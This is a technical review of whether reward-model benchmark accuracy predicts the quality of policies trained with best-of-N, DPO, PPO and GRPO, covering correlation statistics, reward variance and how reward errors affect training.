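Most of the studies report a correlation between accuracy and outcome. For reward models with accuracies $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how well the ranking of reward models by accuracy matches the ranking of the chat models trained with them. One very inaccurate reward model that produces a very bad chat model can create a high Pearson correlation on its own. It affects Spearman's correlation much less, because ranks ignore how far behind the others it is.

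A correlation from a handful of reward models might have come out quite differently with another handful. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval for a study of $n$ reward models:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r = 0.87$ and 113 reward models, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91. For $r = 0.4$ and 13 reward models, it runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, a range that includes both almost no relation and a strong one. $n$ is the number of reward models, so adding test questions does not narrow the interval. The method also assumes that the reward models are independent. Ten variants of one base model, trained on the same data, carry less information than ten unrelated reward models, so an interval calculated from them is too narrow.

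Correlations also weaken when all the reward models have similar accuracy. Suppose that accuracy and outcome have a linear relation with the same scatter everywhere, and that a study includes only reward models whose accuracies spread $u$ times as widely as in the whole population. The expected correlation changes from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the spread of accuracies shrinks to a fifth, a correlation of 0.87 becomes 0.33. A study of nine reward models from that narrower group would find a negative correlation about one time in five by chance. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 among reward models whose accuracies all lay between about 73 and 76%. We can infer little from that about how a reward model with 60% accuracy would have done.

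### The experiments of 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human judges by letting one reward model stand in for human preferences. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers measured a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and its usefulness by the ratio

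$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, mainly because reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, though many fields would count these correlations as moderate or strong. The results are hard to generalise because the 90 pairs were drawn from ten reward models and are far from independent. All ten also shared a base model and differed mainly in random label noise, whereas real reward models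 differ in their biases too.

If a reward model's errors were only independent noise, its accuracy would determine the outcome of best-of-N sampling. Wen and colleagues analyse a case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. They solve the resulting equations numerically, but the equations also have a simple closed-form solution. A reward model with accuracy $a$ obtains a fraction $\sin(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2}))$ of the gain that the gold reward would give, for any N. This fraction is 45% at an accuracy of 0.65, 71% at 0.75 and 89% at 0.85. Their measurements did not follow the theory closely. When one reward model served as gold, quality hardly fell as selection became more severe, but when another did, quality fell for nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar. The errors in the second case must have had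 some structure that independent noise lacks.

How well accuracy predicted the trained model also depended on the test pairs. In this experiment, measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers lowered the Spearman correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the error. The quality of the answers made more difference. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a very good and a middling answer, probably because a policy under PPO soon produces mostly good answers. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.

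Testing a reward model on the same subject as the task made its accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, but not reliably of PPO results. Accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because they all update the same network. They also found that scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

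In experiments with small models, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. Separate reward models, chosen for their high accuracy on each task, scored the language models, so the result may not hold for human judges. It may also not hold for larger models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more accurate reward model always produces a better language model.

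Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments to test how well reward-model accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model. They took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and a lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. The rejected answer's rank was drawn at random but was the same for every reward model. The researchers then trained each copy on its pairs with DPO.

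They placed the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified Llama models. They used the votes to give each model an Elo rating. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The nine models scored between 1172 and 1216, each with a margin of error of about ten points. At those ratings, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four scored slightly below the model they had started from, but the differences were within the margin of error.

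The researchers compared these ratings with many ways of scoring a reward model, which they published as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Plain accuracy on individual votes from Chatbot Arena predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known chat models in the right order had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

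The negative correlation may have arisen because Frick and colleagues had selected reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores varied little, and a sample of nine models can easily produce a negative correlation by chance. The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain. Its Fisher interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers found it after examining 12 metrics in 12 domains, where the best result tends to be higher than it would be in a fresh sample. Because the accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, the result is good evidence that accuracy on one population's votes helps predict that population's later votes, but it doesn't show whether the same reward models would produce better results for other users or on maths benchmarks.

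### RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 and with PPO

RewardBench 2 includes the largest test of this kind. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model that had not yet gone through preference training, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they then kept the answer it scored highest (best-of-16). The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average benchmark scores of the answers they selected.

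Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain. The maths domain predicted maths and coding results particularly well, so the separate domain scores can help a team that cares about one skill. The Focus and Ties domains were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests what they measure.

The correlation is partly due to the similarity of the two tasks. On RewardBench 2 a reward model picks the correct answer out of four, and in best-of-16 it picks one out of sixteen. In both tasks, it has no influence on how the answers are written. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model to write the best-of-16 answers. When they tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference and the results were less informative. A team with a strong chat model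 can expect a smaller benefit from best-of-16 and probably a weaker correlation.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO on the same starting model with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The reward models learned from two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Seven of the 17 runs illustrate the pattern:

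| Model from which the reward model started | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, higher learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
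| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the 17 reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on the Tulu data with ordinary labels. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score produced the best PPO result. Differences of about a point may be only variation between runs, so the benchmark gave no useful guidance within this group. Malik and colleagues note that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that reward models with different accuracy performed similarly well in PPO.

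Below this range, accuracy did matter. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on data with deliberately flipped labels. The one that scored 42.0 on the reward-model benchmark produced a chat model that scored 56.4. The next scored 21.9, slightly worse than random guessing, and left the chat model's score unchanged. The last scored 6.1, so it had learned to prefer wrong answers, and training against it with PPO lowered the chat model's score by 16 points.

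These three reward models largely determine the overall correlation. Across all 17 runs, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between accuracy and PPO results, but a Spearman correlation of −0.04. Removing the worst reward model reduces the Pearson correlation to 0.21. For the remaining 16 reward models, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 results is still 0.87. The 0.72 figure is therefore quite misleading about how well the benchmark ranks usable reward models for PPO.

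PPO results also depended on the model each reward model started from. The most accurate of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It gave the best result in best-of-16 but barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same pretrained model and use the same tokeniser, so they differ only in their later training. This alone made a difference of about six points between two reward models with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. With Tulu data alone, the Llama-based reward model was about nine points more accurate than the Tulu-based one, but its PPO result was about three points lower. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty.

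Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did somewhat worse, with PPO results of 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. But the Tulu data also include answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so a reward model trained only on Skywork data may not have been trained on the policy's answers either, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

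It also does not explain why a reward model's starting point matters so much. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they started from. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards sounding like Llama, but nobody has tested whether this causes the loss. Only three of the 17 runs used a Llama-based reward model, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is fairly clear. The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, so they show what a careful team could achieve and may not reflect declines in quality later in a run.

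Based on these results, Malik and colleagues advise teams to use a top reward model's recipe rather than download its checkpoint, the finished set of weights. The recipe is the preference data and training settings, which a team would apply to a copy of its own policy. For someone training Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, downloading the reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark would have given a worse result than applying the same data and settings to Tulu. The Tulu-based reward model scored only 67.9 on the benchmark, but its PPO result was 60.4. The downloaded reward model would have been the better choice for best-of-16, which does not change the policy.

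To follow this advice, the team must train its own reward model, which it can do only if the developers of the top model have released their data. A comparison of recipes on the team's own base model would help it choose one, but public leaderboards seldom provide this.

### Benchmarks for cultural and personal preferences

A benchmark closer to the intended use might predict PPO results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one built from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. Its questions have the same four-answer format as RewardBench 2.

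They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, then tested the trained models on three multilingual benchmarks with questions about culture. Scores on their own reward-model benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%. Both comparisons used the same reward models and the same trained chat models, so neither the optimiser nor the choice of reward models can explain the difference. It evidently helped that their benchmark more closely matched what the three culture benchmarks test.

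The study is hard to reconcile with the base-model effect. It used the same starting policy as the RewardBench 2 experiments and reward models from various base models, yet accuracy still predicted the results of reinforcement learning. Perhaps the 17 reward models differed so much in cultural knowledge that these differences outweighed the loss from a mismatched base model, or perhaps GRPO is less sensitive to the mismatch than PPO. Finding out would require training with both algorithms and the same reward models.

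Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, make a similar claim for individual users. Each of their 2,830 items has two answers of good general quality, one that addresses what the user cares about and one that avoids it. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest domain. To test how well the benchmark predicts a chat model's performance, they used six reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, and had a larger Qwen model judge whether the answers met each user's criteria.

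The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The two older personalised benchmarks in the comparison had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, and Ma and colleagues conclude that their own benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion. The approximate confidence interval for 0.37 runs from −0.63 to 0.91, and a random ordering of six models would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

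The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, scored only slightly better than random guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best chat model. Leaving it out raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. A correlation that one model can change so much is very weak evidence about reward models in general. Some of the PPO runs also look unstable. One reward model raised the score in one domain from 0.15 to 0.36 and lowered it in another from 0.14 to 0.02. The runs had no KL penalty, which may have contributed.

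Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with 95% confidence intervals of about three percentage points on either side of each accuracy. About a thousand questions per domain are therefore enough to measure one reward model's accuracy well. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only six reward models, and more questions would not change that. Their other main result is a score of 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top of the list. NDCG is not on the same scale as a correlation, and one of the older benchmarks scored 0.66 on it with a Spearman correlation of just 0.03.

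### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results seem to conflict less than their conclusions do. The intervals in the table use Fisher's method and assume independent reward models, so they are probably too narrow.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-N | Another reward model's score | 0.75 | not comparable |
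| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | Another reward model's score | 0.64 | not comparable |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | GRPO | Cultural benchmarks | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 at 0.77 |
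| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Model judge | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The optimiser accounts for part of the disagreement. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, which used the same reward models and starting policy for both methods, accuracy was closely related to performance with best-of-16 but hardly at all with PPO, once the worst reward model was left out. The two averages used somewhat different benchmarks, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Best-of-N selects among answers that the starting model already gives, while PPO changes the model's answers and continues to score the new ones with the reward model.

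The DPO experiment resembles best-of-N in that its reward models ranked only answers from the untrained model and never scored the policy as it changed. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may place different demands on a reward model and is more prone to overoptimisation. Their 0.77 is therefore better evidence about how reward models perform when labelling preference data than about how they perform in a reinforcement-learning loop.

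The choice of outcome measure matters most when a study compares two benchmarks on the same trained models. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes predicted later Arena votes, while accuracy on RewardBench did not. Similarly, the cultural benchmark predicted cultural results, while the translated RewardBench did not. In both studies, the better predictor resembled the outcome and was built by the people running the comparison. Independent researchers have not yet repeated either study. If the pattern holds, the predictive power of accuracy depends on how closely the test pairs resemble the outcome, so no single study could settle it in general, and a team would need test pairs that resemble its own users' requests.

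The choice of which reward models to include has perhaps the largest effect on the reported figures. A benchmark looks predictive if the sample includes deliberately damaged reward models, but useless if it includes only the top performers. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human-preference test over their 17 reward models. Among the nine usable Tulu-based reward models, the correlation is only 0.42. An engineer usually has to choose among reward models that are all reasonably good, so the correlations over narrow groups are more relevant to that choice, though they are also the least certain.

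Current evidence supports rejecting a reward model with a low accuracy score, but gives little support for choosing one for PPO because of a small advantage near the top of a leaderboard. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also starts from the observation that more accurate reward models do not necessarily train stronger language models, and examines whether this might be explained by how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers.

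## Why reward models of equal accuracy train different policies

Suppose four answers to one prompt are, from best to worst, A, B, C, D. One reward model swaps the top two and ranks them B, A, C, D. Another swaps the bottom two and ranks them A, B, D, C. Both order five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. In best-of-4 sampling with these answers, the first model selects B and the second selects A.

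The two reward models do equally well at best-of-2. If it draws two different answers at random, each model picks the worse one in one case out of six. With three different answers, the top-swapping model fails to pick the best one whenever the draw includes both A and B, which happens half the time. The bottom-swapping model always picks the best one, because any three of the answers include A or B. Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but as N grows, best-of-N depends increasingly on the order of the top answers.

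The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on the policy. A weak chat model that only writes C and D would learn the right preference from the top-swapping model and the wrong one from the bottom-swapping model, whose accuracy on those two answers is zero.

Best-of-N uses only the order of a reward model's scores, but policy-gradient methods also use the distances between them, so two reward models that rank every answer identically can still train different policies.

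### Score gaps and the speed of training

A language model converts numbers called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Real models do this one token at a time, but the effect is easier to see if every complete answer has its own logit. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of answer $y$ is then

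$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. $V$ lies halfway between their scores, so the gradient for the better answer is 0.5 times half the gap, or 0.25 times the gap. A gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Two reward models with these gaps both rank the pair correctly, but the one with the narrow gap gives a push a hundred times weaker.

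*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this observation to any number of answers with a quantity called reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the policy to prompt $x$. In the two-answer example, the variance is 0.25 for the wide gap and 0.000025 for the narrow one. A reward model has high variance for a policy if it gives very different rewards to the answers the policy tends to write. Large reward gaps between answers the policy never writes don't affect the variance.

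The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is of order

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}$$

and it applies whichever reward measures the gain, including the gold reward. When the variance is low, the gradient is small. The higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training has started. For the narrow gap, whose variance is 10,000 times lower, the minimum time is about 22 times longer. For a simpler "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every answer, the minimum is inversely proportional to the standard deviation and becomes 100 times longer, as the gradients above suggest.

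The theorem covers any language model that uses softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Its constants depend on answer length, the KL coefficient and the network. It gives only a minimum training time, so it shows that low variance makes training slow but not that high variance makes it fast.

A further theorem, for tabular policies only, shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The four answers illustrate roughly how this works. A reward model that scores A, B, C and D at 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0 ranks every pair correctly but hardly changes the policy. One that scores A at 1 and B, C and D at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 quickly makes A more probable, although its accuracy is only 50% because it misranks every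 pair that doesn't include A. With more possible answers, the accuracy of such a reward model can fall towards zero.

Training for longer with the accurate reward model would help only if there were no KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact solution given earlier would make A only 3% more probable than D if the two began equally probable. The theorem shows that such reward models exist but doesn't show that they are common. The researchers stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly.

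### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

To test the theory, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to serve as the starting policy. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on the same prompts, varying the share of preference pairs made up of the policy's own answers from 0 to 100%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose answers other models wrote. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which doesn't change how the answers to any prompt rank.

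Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the variance without changing how well a reward model separates answers, so the researchers first put all the reward models on the same overall scale. The reward variance is then roughly the share of score variation between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't help the policy choose an answer.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
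|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO, three times for each reward. The shrunken gold reward raised the gold score significantly more slowly than the less accurate proxy reward models did. Even the unaltered gold reward raised it more slowly at first than one of the proxies, which is consistent with the gold reward's low variance. Accuracy mattered more later in training. With a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Policies trained with the accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

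After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, so the Fisher confidence interval for 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

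Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise and fall together, as the table shows, so this experiment can't separate their effects on the trained policy. Four repeat experiments changed the policy, its fine-tuning data, the gold reward or the way of normalising scores. In these, variance still predicted fairly well how fast the policy gained proxy reward, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. So there is good evidence that variance affects the speed of optimisation, but variance is a much less reliable guide to the quality of the resulting chat model.

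### The best reward model changes with the policy

Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. The paper proves this for an extreme case. Two reward models each give 1 to a single good answer and −1 to everything else, but the good answer is different for each. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The second reward model is better for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first.

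The researchers also trained several small chat models against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward for four of these chat models, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
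| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The columns are ordered from the highest score on the original RewardBench (90.9) to the lowest (65.4). RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B SFT but narrowly the worst for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although both policies come from the same pretrained model. Some differences, such as the 0.003 between the two best results for Pythia-1B, are within the variation between runs.

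High reward variance alone is not enough, as RM-Gemma-2B shows. Of the four reward models, it had the highest reward variance for every policy in the table, and each policy's training reward rose most when RM-Gemma-2B supplied it. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, the training reward rose by 0.898 with RM-Gemma-2B and by 0.487 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B. But RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and the gold reward rose slightly less with it than with GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

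Reward variance might also help explain why a more accurate Llama-based reward model trained a worse Tulu policy in the PPO experiments described earlier, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variance.

### Methods that rescale the rewards

An obvious remedy for small gaps is to enlarge them. GRPO does this automatically in its original form. After subtracting the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, it divides by the group's standard deviation:

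$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

In a group of two answers, GRPO's normalization gives them +1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 1 or by 0.01, so the hundredfold difference in the gradient disappears. Multiplying all the gold reward's scores for a prompt by 0.001 shrinks their mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so GRPO training should proceed almost exactly as it would with the unaltered reward.

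The experiments with that reward model don't test this prediction, because they used RLOO, which does not divide by the spread, and normalised each reward model with one constant for all prompts. The slow training they found is therefore good evidence about RLOO and versions of GRPO that leave out the division, but not about the original GRPO.

Rescaling has no effect when all the answers in a group receive the same score. If a policy writes the only rewarded answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will contain it less than 1% of the time, and the policy will learn nothing from the other groups. This is the situation in the proof about different policies. The researchers also repeated their comparison of public reward models, this time with GRPO, and the best reward model again depended on the policy.

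Rescaling also amplifies noise. If a reward model gives two equally good answers slightly different scores because of their punctuation, GRPO rescales that difference as it would a difference in quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns similarly about multiplying all rewards by a large constant, and reports that doing so did not change the results in preliminary tests.

When GRPO divides the scores by their spread, the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. Suppose one reward model scores answers A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly. GRPO turns the first set of scores into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so B becomes more probable. It turns the second set into 1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, so B becomes less probable. Although B is the second-best answer, making it less probable may get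 the policy to A sooner.

### How a wrong score can help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training and use the result to sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Four of them also worked on the reward-variance paper. In their model, each answer has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters $\theta$. Under gradient training, the logit changes at the rate

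$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

where the advantage $A(y) = r(y) - V$ is the answer's score minus the policy's current average. The first term is the answer's effect on itself. The sum adds the effects of the other answers, which depend on how similar their features are to those of $y$. If the features are orthogonal and of length one, the sum vanishes and the rate is simply $\pi(y)A(y)$, the same expression as in the two-answer example.

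A common answer with a modest advantage can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one with a large advantage. One of their simulations has five answers, which can be treated as answers to the blue-sky prompt. The policy gives the Rayleigh explanation with probability 0.05, a vague explanation with probability 0.5, and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.15. The gold rewards are 1 for the Rayleigh explanation, 0.8 for the vague one and −1 for each wrong one.

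The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0. The Rayleigh answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the vague answer's rises eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the Rayleigh answer at first becomes less probable, although it has the highest reward. The policy soon gives the vague answer almost every time. If it gives the vague answer 99% of the time and the Rayleigh answer 1%, the average reward is 0.802, and the Rayleigh answer's logit rises at a rate of about 0.002, or 4% of its initial rate. The policy will reach the Rayleigh answer only after a long delay.

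Suppose a faulty reward model scores the vague answer at −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, and only the Rayleigh answer scores above it, so that answer's probability rises from the first step. In the simulations, the policy trained with this faulty reward went directly to the best answer, while the policy trained with the correct reward stalled at the mediocre one. The stall lasted longer when the best answer was rarer at the start.

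Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability, $\pi_0(y_\star)$, falls. The time needed to get close to that answer grows at least in proportion to $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward, and at most in proportion to $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$ with the faulty one. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows very slowly, however. Even for an initial probability of one in a million, the different exponents account for a factor of only about 3. The proof also requires conditions that the simulation doesn't meet, including an initial probability below about 1.4% for the best answer, so stalling is evidently possible in more cases than the theorem covers.

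In this example, choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have meant choosing the worse one for training. The correct reward starts with a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the faulty one. But training on the correct reward slows later, when the policy concentrates on one answer and the variance falls to about 0.0004 at the 99% point. Measuring variance before training can't reveal this slowdown.

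The full classification depends on what the policy writes as well as on the reward model's mistake:

| Error | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes | Benign |
| A low score for a mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one | Beneficial, because the policy avoids stalling there |
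| A middling score for a bad answer that the policy writes more often than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may stall there |
| A score for a bad answer that is higher than the best answer's score | Harmful, because the policy may learn to give the bad answer |

The guarantee about rare answers holds only for short training runs, because the highest initial probability it allows for wrongly scored answers shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length one, each additional unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000. A long run can therefore make an overrated answer common even if the policy hardly ever gave it at first.

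The theory assumes a linear softmax policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, and leaves out the KL penalty. Simulations with gradients estimated from samples gave similar results. Treating each answer as unrelated to the others may be a bigger simplification, because answers in a real language model share parameters. A further analysis in the paper shows that this sharing can change the conclusion. If the features of the mediocre and best answers point in opposing directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the features are very similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be necessary for reaching the best one. The vague sky answer and the Rayleigh answer share much of their wording, so a low score for the vague one might hinder training after all.

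GRPO's rescaling should shorten the stall but not prevent it. With one prompt and exact gradients, dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes, so the vague answer would still dominate for a while. With sampled groups, the policy could also stop producing the Rayleigh answer. Shang and colleagues observed stalling under GRPO when they gave partial credit for half-correct answers, and a later section describes that experiment.

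### Harm-aware accuracy

The classification suggests a different way to count a reward model's mistakes. Harm-aware accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt, because such answers are unlikely to gain probability. An item with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$ counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}$$

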